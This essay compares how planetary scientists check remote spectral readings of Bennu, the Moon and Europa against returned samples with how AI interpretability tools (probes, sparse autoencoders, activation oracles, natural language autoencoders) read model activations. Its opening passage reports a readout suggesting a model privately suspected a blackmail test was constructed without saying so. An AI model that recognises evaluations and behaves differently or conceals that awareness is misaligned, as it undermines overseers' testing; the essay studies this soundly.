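# Checking remote readings against ground truth: what planetary spectroscopy suggests for AI interpretability

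## Minerals, model internals and the question of ground truth

Planetary scientists use remote spectroscopy to work out what a distant surface is made of from the light that comes off it. AI interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network represents from the numbers it computes on the way to its output. Both infer something hidden from something measured, and both can get it wrong, but the two fields differ in how often anyone discovers the errors.

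NASA's OSIRIS-REx spacecraft reached Bennu, a near-Earth asteroid about half a kilometre across, in December 2018. Hamilton, Simon and colleagues (2019) inferred from the light measured by two of its spectrometers that water-bearing, clay-like minerals dominate the surface (*Evidence for widespread hydrated minerals on asteroid (101955) Bennu*). The spacecraft later collected a sample of the surface, and its capsule brought 121.6 grams to Earth in September 2023. *Visible, near-, and thermal infrared spectra of asteroid Bennu samples* (Hamilton, Cloutis and colleagues, 2026) describes checking the remote readings against this material as a major objective of the mission. Laboratories have since confirmed most of the 2019 reading and corrected part of it.

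In May 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic had no equivalent of the sample capsule to check their readings against. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes their tool, which turns the internal state of a language model into sentences. They used it on one of the company's own models, Claude Opus 4.6, in a simulated scenario that tests whether the model will resort to blackmail. In one run the model wrote nothing about suspecting a test, yet the tool produced the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The researchers had indirect evidence that such phrases were meaningful, but wrote that they could not validate them against ground truth "because the model's underlying beliefs are unobservable".

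Planetary scientists have repeatedly been able to learn which of their remote readings were right. Applying their lessons to readings that nobody can check in the same way is reasoning by analogy, in which we expect two cases that share some features to share another. That expectation is justified only as far as the shared features are relevant to the other one, and the comparison is not an established method for judging interpretability tools. Rocks and neural networks have very little in common. The case for comparing them rests on similarities in how people make inferences about them, and each parallel needs evidence from both fields before it can support a conclusion.

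### What a spectrum is

When sunlight falls on a mineral grain, some of it bounces off the surface, some passes through, and the grain absorbs the rest. The light that isn't absorbed may hit other grains and eventually escape towards an observer. In *About Reflectance Spectroscopy*, Clark calls the human eye a crude reflectance spectrometer, because we can tell red hematite from green olivine by the wavelengths each one scatters. A spectrometer measures the intensity of light in many narrow wavelength intervals, including some far outside the visible range. Dividing the intensity of the reflected light by that of the incoming sunlight at each wavelength gives the surface's reflectance spectrum.

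The shape of that spectrum depends on how strongly the mineral absorbs. For light of a single wavelength travelling through a material, Beer's law gives

I = I₀ e^(−kx),

where I₀ is the intensity going in, x the distance travelled, I the intensity left over, and k the absorption coefficient of the material. The coefficient changes with wavelength. Where it is high, little light survives the trip through the grain and the spectrum dips. Spectroscopists call such a dip an absorption band, and they describe it by its centre (the wavelength where it is deepest), its width and its depth. They measure depth against the continuum, which is the smoother background on which the band sits:

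D = 1 − R_b / R_c,

with R_b the reflectance at the bottom of the band and R_c the reflectance the continuum would have at that wavelength. The quantities can be very small. OVIRS, the OSIRIS-REx spectrometer for reflected light, had to detect a 5% absorption feature on a surface that reflects only 3% of the light falling on it, as Reuter, Simon and colleagues (2017) explain in *The OSIRIS-REx Visible and InfraRed Spectrometer (OVIRS)*. If the 5% is a depth in the sense just given, reflectance falls from 3% to 2.85%, and the instrument has to register a difference of about one and a half thousandths of the incoming sunlight.

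Minerals absorb light at particular wavelengths mainly because of their electrons and the vibrations of their chemical bonds. An atom's electrons absorb only light with the right energy to lift them from one energy level to another, and in a crystal the neighbouring atoms shift those levels. Iron is the most common example. Bishop, Bell and Moersch (2019) place the features of one form of iron near 1 and 2 micrometres when it is in the mineral pyroxene. The same iron absorbs differently in a different crystal, so a spectrum can indicate the mineral as well as the element. Chemical bonds behave roughly like springs with weights on the ends, and each kind of bond absorbs light at the frequencies at which it vibrates. A bonded oxygen and hydrogen pair (hydroxyl) usually absorbs near 2.7 to 2.8 micrometres, depending on the metal atom next to it. The clay-like minerals that Hamilton and colleagues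 inferred at Bennu contain hydroxyl, and a band near 2.7 micrometres was a large part of their evidence.

Surfaces also emit light. A sunlit asteroid is warm enough to glow in the infrared, though far too cool to glow visibly. Emissivity is the ratio of this glow to that of a blackbody, an ideal emitter at the same temperature. A plot of emissivity against wavelength is called a thermal emission spectrum, and minerals leave bands in it too. For an opaque surface, emissivity equals one minus reflectance, a rule known as Kirchhoff's law. Hamilton and colleagues used this rule to convert laboratory reflectance measurements of polished Bennu sections into a form they could compare with the spacecraft's thermal data.

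Different wavelength ranges reveal different minerals. OVIRS covered 0.4 to 4.3 micrometres. Its companion instrument OTES, which recorded emitted heat, covered about 5.7 to 100 micrometres, which includes the main vibrational bands of silicates, carbonates, sulfates and several other mineral groups. Clark notes that quartz has no diagnostic features in the visible and near-infrared, so one has to look for it near 10 micrometres. Finding no sign of quartz in the visible and near-infrared is therefore no evidence that it is absent.

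### From flyby to laboratory

How much a mission can learn depends on how close it gets and how long it stays. According to NASA's *Spacecraft Classification*, flyby spacecraft such as the two Voyagers, which observe a target as they pass it, carried out the first reconnaissance of the solar system. An orbiter can stay to map a whole body and observe the same place under different lighting. Both rely mostly on remote sensing, and each spectrum they take blends everything in the instrument's field of view. *The OSIRIS-REx Thermal Emission Spectrometer (OTES) Instrument* (Christensen, Hamilton and colleagues, 2017) describes a plan to map all of the asteroid Bennu at a resolution of 40 metres and the sampling site at about 4 metres. A 40-metre patch of an asteroid can hold boulders, gravel and dust of more than one kind.

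Landers and rovers can touch what they measure. The Soviet Venera landers analysed the chemistry of rocks on Venus, and in 1997 the rover Sojourner placed an instrument on rocks on Mars. NASA's *Science Instruments* describes how a curium source in the instrument bombarded the rock with alpha particles, and how the returning particles and X-rays revealed the rock's composition. But a lander can examine only one spot and a rover only a short track, with whatever equipment engineers could make small and tough enough to fly.

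Sample return removes the limit on what equipment can be used. Davidson and Barnes (2024), in the Eos article *The Past, Present, and Future of Extraterrestrial Sample Return*, write that orbital data cover scales from centimetres to hundreds of metres or more, while samples give information from centimetres down to atoms. They add that laboratory results can contradict interpretations based only on remote observation. Meteorites are much cheaper than returned samples, but nobody knows exactly where on their parent bodies they came from, and contact with Earth's air and water alters them. Returned material is scarce. Barnes and Davidson (2025), in *To See a World in a Grain of Sand*, count about 385 kilograms from six celestial bodies, and their list of missions shows that nearly all of it is from the Moon.

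### Layers, activations and readouts

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates each token's list in turn, mixing in information from earlier tokens, and the model converts the final result into probabilities for the next token. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write as h_l for layer l. In a large model, an activation has thousands of entries. They are unlabeled because training sets the calculation that produces them, and no programmer assigned them meanings. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the same work, compares activations to neural activity in the brain because both are hard to decode.

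Anyone who runs the model can copy its activations exactly, with no distance, atmosphere or dust in the way, so the only difficulty is working out what the numbers mean. A readout is any statement or score about a model's internal state produced by a tool built for this purpose. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a labelled property from activations, produces a score, which might be high for text in French and low for other text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), the tool in the opening example, produces sentences. It consists of two models: one describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from those words alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the activation closely but does not directly reward true descriptions.

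Readouts also differ in whether they describe the passage or the model. If an NLA's readout is that a passage concerns Korean historical records, a reader can check it by reading the passage. Reading the passage can't establish whether the model has registered a test, because that is a claim about the model. The claim that the registered information affects what the model does next is stronger still. It needs more than evidence that the information is present in an activation, because later layers may never use it.

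### What counts as ground truth

Ground truth here means knowledge of the right answer obtained independently of the reading being tested, so what counts as ground truth depends on the reading. Before the spacecraft reached Bennu, astronomers had studied the asteroid by telescope, and the mission team had gathered 111 of its estimated properties into a reference document. Lauretta, Balram-Knutson and colleagues (2017), in *OSIRIS-REx*, planned to use the spacecraft's measurements as ground truth for those telescopic estimates. Hamilton and colleagues (2019) expected the returned sample to provide the final ground truth for the spacecraft's own spectra.

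Two methods can agree and both be wrong if they share a mistaken assumption. OVIRS and OTES are different instruments working at different wavelengths, but both observe only the surface of Bennu, so neither could reveal that the inside of a boulder differs from its surface. Interpretability methods can have a similar problem. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, and like an NLA it learns by reconstructing activations. When the two agree, they may both be picking up the same fact about the model, or the same accidental feature of the activations they learned from.

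Agreement between methods is still useful, especially when the methods would fail in different ways. Besides comparing tools, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues altered the situation, for instance by rewriting test prompts to look more like ordinary use, and checked whether the readout moved in the direction they had predicted. The tool could have failed this check, so passing it is fairly good corroboration. It is not ground truth, because the check assumes that a more realistic prompt makes the model less inclined to represent the exchange as a test, and the researchers had no independent way to confirm that either.

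Interpretability researchers sometimes have ground truth, usually because they created it. They can put a fact in a model's input, or train a model (called a model organism) to have a known hidden behaviour, and see whether a tool recovers it. This is closer to testing a spectrometer on a labelled mineral than to checking a remote reading of an asteroid against a returned sample.

### Three questions about a reading

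Asking whether a reading was right involves three questions, which need different evidence. The first is measurement, or whether the instrument measures correctly. The second is identification, or whether the measurement identifies the thing. The third is transfer, or whether one checked case supports claims about unchecked ones.

Measurement is the most tractable part of spectroscopy. Christensen and colleagues needed their instrument, OTES, to determine the abundances of minerals in a mixture to within 10%. A moderate band in such a mixture lowers emissivity to about 0.95, a depth of 0.05. They knew from laboratory work and earlier missions that the noise must be no more than a sixteenth of the band depth, so OTES could tolerate an error of 0.05/16, or about 0.003, which requires a signal 320 times stronger than the noise. OTES also carried a blackbody target so that the team could keep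 checking its calibration in flight. A language model's activations can be copied with almost no measurement error, so the main concern is the tool that reads them. For example, an NLA generates its words partly at random, so two runs on the same activation can yield different sentences.

Even a flawless measurement may not settle what was measured. The OVIRS team measured the centre of Bennu's hydroxyl band at 2.74 ± 0.01 micrometres. That position depends on the mineral's structure and composition, and Hamilton and colleagues (2019) cite experiments suggesting that space weathering, the alteration of an airless surface by solar wind and tiny impacts, may also shift it. Different combinations of mineral and weathering history could therefore produce a band at the same position. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced a similar ambiguity when they used an automatic grader to count readouts that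 indicated awareness of a test. Their main difficulty was separating sentences that referred to a test from sentences that only described the task's format or subject, because the task might be an exam question in either case.

Barnes and Davidson concede that scientists "will never sample everything" and so have to extrapolate from the samples they hold. One of the OSIRIS-REx mission's five objectives was to improve asteroid astronomy by finding out how well telescopes had done on Bennu and using the answer to reinterpret a century of observations of other asteroids. This works to the extent that the other asteroids resemble Bennu in whatever made the telescope readings right or wrong, and the Bennu sample alone cannot show that they do. Interpretability researchers face the same problem when a tool has recovered a planted fact from one model and they apply it to a different model, or to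 a state of the same model that nobody planted.

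## How a mineral is inferred from light, and why the answer may not be unique

Identifying a mineral from detected light takes several steps, and most of the assumptions that can make the answer wrong enter after the measurement. A detector records the surface's reflectance combined with the Sun's spectrum, the effects of the instrument and, for a telescope on the ground, absorption by Earth's atmosphere. Calibration separates these. *Salts and radiation products on the surface of Europa* (Brown and Hand, 2013) describes this process for observations of Jupiter's icy moon with the Keck telescope in Hawaii. Brown and Hand divided Europa's spectrum by that of a Sun-like star observed through a similar thickness of air, which removes the sunlight and most of the atmospheric absorption. They then corrected for the remaining absorption and for small false features that depended on where the light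 fell on the detector. They estimated that their absolute reflectances were accurate to about 10%, and expected comparisons between places to be considerably more accurate. Partly for this reason, spectroscopists rely more on the shapes of bands than on overall brightness.

Calculating a band's depth, 1 − R_b/R_c, requires the continuum reflectance R_c. Nobody can observe the continuum beneath a band, so the analyst draws it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Spectral interpretation of late-stage mare basalt mineralogy unveiled by Chang’E-5 samples*, used straight lines that touch the spectrum on either side of each band. For a band near 1 micrometre, the line touches the spectrum at a point between 0.6 and 0.8 micrometres on one side and between 1.3 and 1.8 on the other. Dividing the spectrum by the line sets the background to 1 and leaves the band as a dip. If a soil reflects 8% of the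 light at the bottom of the dip and the line is at 10% there, the depth is 1 − 0.08/0.10 = 0.2. Liu and colleagues then fitted a smooth curve to the dip and took its lowest point as the band centre.

Drawing the continuum differently changes a band's measured depth and can shift its centre. Brown and Hand used a method they called crude to draw the continuum for one faint band on Europa, and warned that the band's strength was therefore uncertain. Bands can also overlap. On Europa, a band of crystalline ice at 1.65 micrometres lies wholly inside a broader ice band centred near 1.5. In *JWST Reveals Spectral Tracers of Recent Surface Modification on Europa*, Cartwright, Hibbitts and colleagues (2025) measured both with the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) and had to subtract one band's area from the other's to separate them.

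The analyst next compares the bands with a spectral library, a collection of laboratory spectra of known materials. This comparison can identify only materials in the library. A good candidate has a band in the right place and no strong bands where the observed spectrum has none. When Brown and Hand found a faint band at 2.07 micrometres on Europa, they searched several published libraries and measured about twenty substances themselves at low temperature. Only magnesium sulfate was a plausible match, either as the mineral epsomite or as frozen brine. However, two of the libraries held only room-temperature spectra, and temperature alters faint features like this one. Brown and Hand also accepted that they could never exclude every other substance.

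### Adding spectra together

Most surfaces are mixtures, so the analyst usually has to work out proportions as well as names. Spectral unmixing estimates how much of each mineral would together produce the observed spectrum. In its simplest form, it assumes that at every wavelength

r = f₁r₁ + f₂r₂ + … + f_k r_k,

where r is the reflectance of the mixture, r_i that of pure mineral i, and f_i its share. The shares can't be negative and must add up to one. A computer searches for the shares that bring the calculated spectrum closest to the observed one.

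This equation is right for minerals that lie in separate patches, because each ray of light meets only one mineral and each patch contributes according to its area. It is also roughly right for coarse, mixed grains in the thermal infrared, because silicates absorb so strongly at their main vibrational bands that hardly any light passes from one grain into the next. Each grain therefore contributes according to its exposed area. The equation is less accurate for dust finer than about a tenth of a millimetre, since light at some wavelengths passes through grains that small.

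Most minerals absorb visible and near-infrared light weakly, so the light passes through or bounces off many grains before it escapes. A single dark grain can absorb light that bright grains would have transmitted or reflected. Dark minerals therefore lower the reflectance by more than their proportion in the mixture would suggest.

A scattering model that the physicist Bruce Hapke published in 1981 gets round this by averaging a different quantity. The single-scattering albedo, ω, is the fraction of the light striking a grain that the grain scatters instead of absorbing. Each encounter involves only one grain, so the ω of a mixture is the average of its minerals' values, weighted by the area that the grains of each present to the light. Analysts convert reflectance to ω and then unmix with the linear equation. For diffuse light and grains that scatter equally in all directions, the two quantities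 are related by

r = (1 − γ) / (1 + γ), with γ = √(1 − ω).

A hypothetical bright mineral with ω = 0.99 reflects 82% of the light on its own, and a dark one with ω = 0.19 reflects 5%. If they lie side by side in equal patches, they reflect the average, about 44%. If their grains are mixed in equal parts, the average ω is 0.59 and the mixture reflects only 22%. Someone who measured 22% and assumed patches would conclude that the dark mineral made up 78% of the surface, when its true share is 50%.

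In *Spectral Mixture Modeling with Laboratory Near-Infrared Data I*, Emran (2025) tried both methods on laboratory mixtures of water ice and frozen hydrated sulfuric acid, with grains about a tenth of a millimetre across. The mixtures contained 10%, 25% and 80% acid. Linear unmixing of the reflectances gave 18%, 40% and 86%, while the Hapke-based method gave 11%, 28% and 82%. The test was easy because Emran knew the grain size, knew there were only two ingredients, and had a pure spectrum of each.

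For the mixture with 10% acid, the linear calculation matched the measured spectrum more closely than the Hapke-based one (a typical misfit of 0.008 against 0.011), but its estimate of the proportions was much worse. A close fit is therefore weak evidence that the proportions are right.

### One spectrum, many mixtures

Even a perfect fit to perfect data can leave the proportions open. Suppose that mineral A has a band of depth 0.5 at one wavelength and none at another, that mineral B has a depth of 0.3 at both, and that the rest of the soil has no bands. Suppose also that depths add in proportion to the shares a and b, which ignores the complications just described, and that space weathering multiplies every depth by the same unknown factor w, which is at most 1. Then the two observed depths are

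D₁ = w(0.5a + 0.3b)
D₂ = w(0.3b).

An instrument measures D₁ = 0.11 and D₂ = 0.06. Fresh soil (w = 1) with 10% A and 20% B would give D₁ = 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.11 and D₂ = 0.06. Soil with w = 0.5, 20% A and 40% B would give D₁ = 0.5 × (0.10 + 0.12) = 0.11 and D₂ = 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06. Both soils fit the measured depths equally well, although the second contains twice as much of each mineral.

There are infinitely many more solutions. The equations fix only the products wa = 0.1 and wb = 0.2, so w can be anything from 0.3, where A and B make up the whole soil, to 1. The share of A could therefore be anywhere between 10% and 33%. A quantity is identifiable if the available data determine a single value for it. The shares of A and B are not identifiable here, but their ratio is, because every solution has twice as much B as A.

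The analyst could solve for w if the rest of the soil had a band of known depth, because that band would supply a third equation and the shares must add up to one. An independent measurement of how weathered the surface is would also give w. A better spectrometer would not help, and neither would more bands of A and B, because weathering would scale those too and the analyst would again learn only wa and wb.

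Even the ratio is reliable only if the list of candidate minerals is complete. A mineral C with depths of 0.55 and 0.30 would produce the same observations if it made up 20% of a fresh soil with no A or B present. An analyst who hadn't considered C would report A and B with an excellent fit, and something similar happened with observations of the Moon.

### Young lavas on the Moon

Dark plains of basalt, a solidified lava, cover about 17% of the Moon's surface. The basalts that the Apollo and Luna missions brought back are more than three billion years old, but crater counts suggested that some lavas on the western near side were much younger. Researchers had no samples of these younger lavas, so they had to infer their minerals from spectra.

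The young lavas had an unusual spectrum, with a broad, lopsided band near 1 micrometre and a weak band near 2 micrometres, both centred at longer wavelengths than in older basalts. Two iron-bearing minerals, pyroxene and olivine, usually dominate such spectra. Olivine has three overlapping absorptions near 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3 micrometres, which merge into one broad band, but it lacks pyroxene's second band near 2 micrometres. Adding olivine to pyroxene therefore widens the first band and weakens the second, much like the spectra that telescopes and orbiters had recorded. Several groups concluded that the young lavas were rich in olivine, and some thought they held more olivine than pyroxene.

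Other researchers then built on this reading to explain how the lavas formed, for example from a mixed, olivine-bearing source deep in the Moon. In 2013, China's Chang'e-3 landed on a plain probably covered by young lava and measured near-infrared spectra and chemical elements on the spot. Researchers who used those measurements still described the lavas as olivine-rich.

Chang'e-5 landed on one of the youngest lava plains in December 2020 and returned 1.731 kilograms of soil, derived from lava about two billion years old. Liu and colleagues took three portions of about 100 milligrams each and measured their reflectance at the same angles as the remote data. The laboratory spectra had the same broad band near 1 micrometre and weak band near 2, with centres averaging 1.02 and 2.23 micrometres. The remote instruments had therefore recorded the features correctly, and any mistake was in how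 people had interpreted them.

X-ray diffraction identifies minerals by their crystal structure instead of their colour. The layers of atoms in a crystal scatter X-rays strongly only at angles that depend on the spacing between the layers, so each mineral produces its own pattern of peaks. Liu and colleagues stirred and remeasured each portion 20 times to keep chance alignments of the grains from distorting the pattern. They then fitted known crystal structures to the whole pattern to calculate the amount of each mineral. Pyroxene far outweighed olivine, by about as much as it does in soils from the older Apollo plains. The pyroxene was rich in iron, and more of it was augite, a high-calcium type, than the low-calcium type. Li Chunlai, the team's leader, said in a CGTN report that the result "came as a surprise to us".

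The crystal structure of pyroxene explains the confusion. Iron can occupy two kinds of site, M1 and M2. Iron in M2 produces the band near 2 micrometres, iron in M1 produces a weaker absorption near 1.2, and both contribute to the band near 1. Calcium ions are large and tend to occupy the roomier M2 sites, which pushes iron into M1. Calcium itself has no band at these wavelengths, so a pyroxene rich in both elements has a weak band near 2 micrometres and extra absorption near 1.2, as does a mixture of ordinary pyroxene and olivine. This calcium-rich pyroxene corresponds to mineral C. Laboratories already had spectra of calcium-rich pyroxenes but no sample of a young lunar basalt, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the lack of a sample contributed to the misreading.

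The spectra also contained a clue that might have prevented the error. Liu and colleagues divided the area of the 1.2-micrometre absorption by the combined area of the absorptions at 1.2 and 2 micrometres. In mixtures of olivine and calcium-rich pyroxene, this ratio exceeds 0.5 if olivine makes up more than half, and the Chang'e-5 soils averaged 0.34. Band centres are less useful because they can fail to reveal olivine even when it makes up about half the mixture. The ratio is a coarse test, since a surface below 0.5 could still contain a good deal of olivine. The team also applied it when they already had the diffraction results.

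The samples are less direct evidence about lavas that nobody has sampled. Liu and colleagues compared the samples with orbital spectra of small, fresh craters on the same plain and found a much closer match (a misfit of 0.031) than with older lavas to the west (0.080). They extended the pyroxene reading to the whole plain with some confidence, and more tentatively to all the Moon's young lavas, which have similar spectra and relatively high iron and titanium. Similar spectra had misled people in the first place, so the match is not strong support on its own, and the 1.2-micrometre ratio and the chemistry matter more. *Mineralogy and chronology of the young mare volcanism in the Procellarum-KREEP-Terrane* (2023) describes a re-examination of orbital data across the Moon that used the samples as ground truth and put olivine in the young basalts below 10%.

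*Compositional characteristics and remote sensing of regional geology* reports less olivine in the samples than in mineral maps from Japan's Kaguya orbiter, and lists several possible contributors to the misleading signal: iron-rich pyroxene, iron-rich glass, space weathering, and fayalite, an iron-rich olivine. Their proportions may vary from one lava flow to the next, so the finding doesn't provide a simple correction for the older maps. *Visible and near-infrared spectral results of Chang’E-5 surficial and subsurface soils* (2024) reports that the maps had also overestimated titanium. Researchers had classed the young lavas as titanium-rich partly from the ratio of ultraviolet to visible reflectance, but soils with similar ratios have quite different titanium contents.

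The same 2024 study found that the samples reflected 1.33 to 1.55 times as much light as the landing site does in orbital data, and that their bands near 1 micrometre were 12% and 16% deep, compared with 10% from orbit. This is probably because the lander's exhaust blew away the finest and most weathered grains. The difference barely affects the case against abundant olivine, which is based on the crystals, but it matters to anyone who uses the samples to calibrate brightness or band depth.

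### Europa's salts and acid

No spacecraft has landed on Europa, but Galileo flew past it repeatedly while orbiting Jupiter, and its near-infrared spectrometer, NIMS, found that the bands of water ice were lopsided over much of the surface. In 1998, as Brown and Hand recount, one group attributed the distortion to hydrated salts, which have water molecules built into their crystals and which an ocean beneath the ice could have left behind. A year later another group showed that hydrated sulfuric acid would fit the spectra equally well. The acid can form without an ocean, because volcanoes on the neighbouring moon Io release sulfur, which Jupiter's magnetic field carries to Europa, where it strikes the ice fast enough to drive chemical reactions. So which material is present affects whether we can learn anything about the ocean from the surface. *Galileo's Multiinstrument Spectral View of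 Europa's Surface Composition* (Fanale, Granahan and colleagues, 1999) records another proposal, that pure coarse ice can have lopsided bands under certain conditions.

The NIMS spectra were too coarse to show the narrow bands that would distinguish the candidates. *Investigating the composition of Europa's surface from NIMS data* (Foix Colonier, Cruz Mermy and colleagues, 2026) counts the mixtures that could explain a single spectrum, taken from a dark streak. An algorithm searched a list of 15 compounds, in five grain sizes each, for every acceptable mixture of a few ingredients, each with a share of at least 10%. It found 183 mixtures that fit within the noise. Only one ingredient, a form of hydrated sulfuric acid, appears in all of them. Like the ratio of A to B in the invented example, its presence is better supported than any complete mixture, though the result still depends on the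 list of 15 and on the assumption of linear mixing. *New insights into Europa's surface using Galileo/NIMS data and MCMC modeling* describes a search with a non-linear scattering model, which also found no unique solution but required water ice and sulfates as well as the acid.

One sensible response is to report only what the data can distinguish. *Pwyll and Manannán Craters as a Laboratory for Constraining Irradiation Timescales* (2024) fitted a variety of salts to NIMS spectra but reported only their total, because many of the candidates lack characteristic bands.

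Brown and Hand's Keck spectra, taken in 2011, had about 40 times the spectral resolution of NIMS. They covered both Europa's leading hemisphere, which faces forward along the orbit, and its trailing hemisphere, which takes most of the sulfur bombardment. For the leading side, the usual linear unmixing produced a seemingly good fit with 35% sulfuric acid hydrate, 36% sulfate salts and the rest ice. But the spectra lacked those salts' small bands at 1.6 and 2.18 micrometres, which should have been visible at the new resolution. Brown and Hand concluded that linear unmixing, given a distorted ice spectrum and a library full of distorted ice spectra, "can nearly always find an adequate fit". They proposed counting a salt as detected only when it shows a distinct band of its own. *Spatially Resolved Spectroscopy of Europa* (2015) reports a similar problem in chaos terrain, where the ice has broken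 up and refrozen. Linear fits favoured sulfate salts there, but direct comparison with laboratory spectra ruled them out as abundant ingredients.

The band at 2.07 micrometres appeared on the trailing side. The best overall fit for that side was 97% acid and 3% ice, but it lacked the band. Brown and Hand could reproduce the band only by fixing magnesium sulfate brine at about 30%, which worsened the fit between 1.4 and 1.8 micrometres, so they suspected that the library lacked at least one ingredient. They still accepted that magnesium sulfate was present because the band was distinct. Since magnesium sulfate occurs in the same places as known products of bombardment, they interpreted it as another such product rather than an ocean salt.

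Brown and Hand suggested that the ocean's own salts are mainly chlorides, which sulfur bombardment turns into sulfates on the trailing side. This was hard to test with the same instrument because chlorides have no distinct bands in the near-infrared. Hubble Space Telescope spectra at shorter wavelengths later revealed absorptions at 0.23 and 0.45 micrometres that match radiation-damaged sodium chloride crystals and appear to coincide with chaos terrain on the leading side, as Yoffe and Shahaf (2026) recount in *Spectral Decomposition Reveals Surface Processes on Europa*. These absorptions are much better evidence than the mixture fits, because the bands are distinctive and Brown and Hand had predicted the salt.

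The original question was whether the surface held salts or acid, and the answer now differs by hemisphere. Yoffe and Shahaf describe the trailing side as dominated by absorptions attributed to hydrated sulfuric acid and magnesium sulfate, and regard the sodium chloride on the leading side as the most striking sign of ocean material. The full composition is still unsettled. Trumbo, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Coverage of Europa’s Heterogeneous Surface with JWST NIRSpec*, announced the first high-quality spectra of the whole moon from about 1.7 to 5.3 micrometres, and still called the hydrated materials "mysterious". Yoffe and Shahaf warn that a laboratory spectrum can't fully account for the range of materials and conditions on Europa. In their own JWST analysis, which concentrated on ice and carbon dioxide, each band was ambiguous on its own, so they used several together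 to narrow the possibilities.

Davis, Trumbo and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Europa's Ocean Chemistry*, a proposal for further JWST observations, report the first convincing detection of carbonates on Europa, in mid-infrared spectra of the trailing side. They call the interpretation of this detection "fundamentally ambiguous" until someone observes the leading side too, because the carbonates could have come from the ocean or from radiation chemistry at the surface.

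The huge, thin cloud of sodium around Europa also provides evidence about the salts. *New Research Reveals Europa's Sodium Cloud Originated from its Interior Ocean* (Williams, 2026) reports that the cloud has stayed remarkably stable over more than two decades of observations. A team led by Boston University traces the sodium to the ocean. This strengthens the case that ocean material reaches the surface, but we can't tell from a loose sodium atom which salt it came from. NASA's Europa Clipper, now on its way to Jupiter, will map the surface in the near-infrared from much closer than JWST can, but it has no lander and no mid-infrared spectrometer to follow up the carbonates.

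## How a statement about a model is inferred from its activations

Interpretability researchers use several tools to turn a language model's activations into readouts. A linear probe gives the least detailed output, a single score. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) lists features, an activation oracle answers questions, and a natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes several sentences without a question. More detailed output helps a reader who doesn't yet know what to look for, but it also contains more claims that can be false.

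### Linear probes

A linear probe takes an activation h as input and outputs the probability p that some property holds, for example that the model is processing a harmful request:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b))).

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation h, w·h is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by its weight, and b is a constant. A researcher collects activations from texts with known labels, and training adjusts w and b until p is high for texts with the property and low for the others. The weights define a direction, and the probe measures how far an activation lies along it. A simpler method sets w to the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that this method worked as well as a fitted probe at flagging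 factual errors in medical answers.

A probe can learn something that only accompanies the property it is meant to detect in its training examples. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how probes for true statements failed on negated statements, which suggests that they had learned a correlate of truth. Analysts of the Moon's young lavas made a similar mistake when they took a broad band in the spectra as a sign of olivine.

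Probes for harmful requests have the same weakness. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), they flagged 29% to 42% of the benign but harmful-sounding prompts in an independent set. A cutoff chosen on one dataset also failed to carry over to another. But probes trained on a base model stayed about as accurate on two models derived from it, even though the relevant direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees. The medical probe transferred well between specialties but unevenly between collections of questions. A probe's accuracy therefore may not carry over to a new setting, but labelled examples from that setting are enough to measure it.

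### Sparse autoencoders

To train a probe, a researcher must choose the property in advance. An SAE needs no labels. It takes an activation x, calculates the strengths f of a large set of features, and uses them to build an approximation x̂ of the activation:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so x̂ is a constant plus a sum of directions, each multiplied by its strength. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) gives a common version of the quantity that training minimises:

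L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖W_dec,i‖.

The reconstruction term, ‖x − x̂‖², is the squared distance between the activation and its approximation. The sparsity term multiplies each feature's strength by the length of its direction and adds up the results, so training favours using few features at once. λ sets the trade-off between the two terms. An SAE usually has more features than the activation has entries. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain this by the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

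The weighted sum resembles the one in spectral unmixing, but an SAE learns its directions from the activations, whereas unmixing uses the spectra of known minerals. The SAE's directions therefore come without names, and more than one set may fit the activations.

After a feature is found, a person or a language model looks at the inputs on which it is most active, writes a label for what they have in common, and tests whether the label predicts where else the feature will be active. Šekrst and Geld note that this test can't distinguish a label for what the feature represents from a label for something correlated with it. A label for a correlate may fail when the text changes.

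The sparsity term also makes the strengths too low. Suppose a single feature should have strength 1, its direction has length 1, and λ = 1. The loss is then (1 − f)² + f, which is smallest at f = 1/2, although f = 1 would reconstruct the activation perfectly. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) calls this error shrinkage. Some later SAEs limit the number of active features directly instead of penalising their strength.

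### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions in ordinary English about activations it is given. Anthropic describes building one from a copy of the target model, the model whose activations are being studied. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens, and the researchers add the target's activations to the oracle's own early activations at those positions. They then train the oracle on questions with known answers. Some questions are about instructions that the target model received but the oracle can't see, such as an instruction to act like a pirate. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether its sentiment is positive. They also train the oracle to predict the words just before or after the activation. This task needs no human labels, so it can supply a great deal of training data.

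This training rewards correct answers whether the oracle read them from the activation or inferred them itself. Anthropic's example is a model that has represented several facts about a user without concluding that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict demographics might draw that conclusion itself, and its correct answer about the user would then misdescribe what the model had concluded.

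The wording of the question can also influence the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings moved the scores by about 10% in either direction. In one of their tests, involving a question about bypassing electronic locks, an oracle confidently invented an explanation about making a brand name memorable. They find an NLA's errors easier to spot because no question suggests an answer to it. They trained the oracles on a single, narrow set of questions, which probably made the oracles worse than they needed to be.

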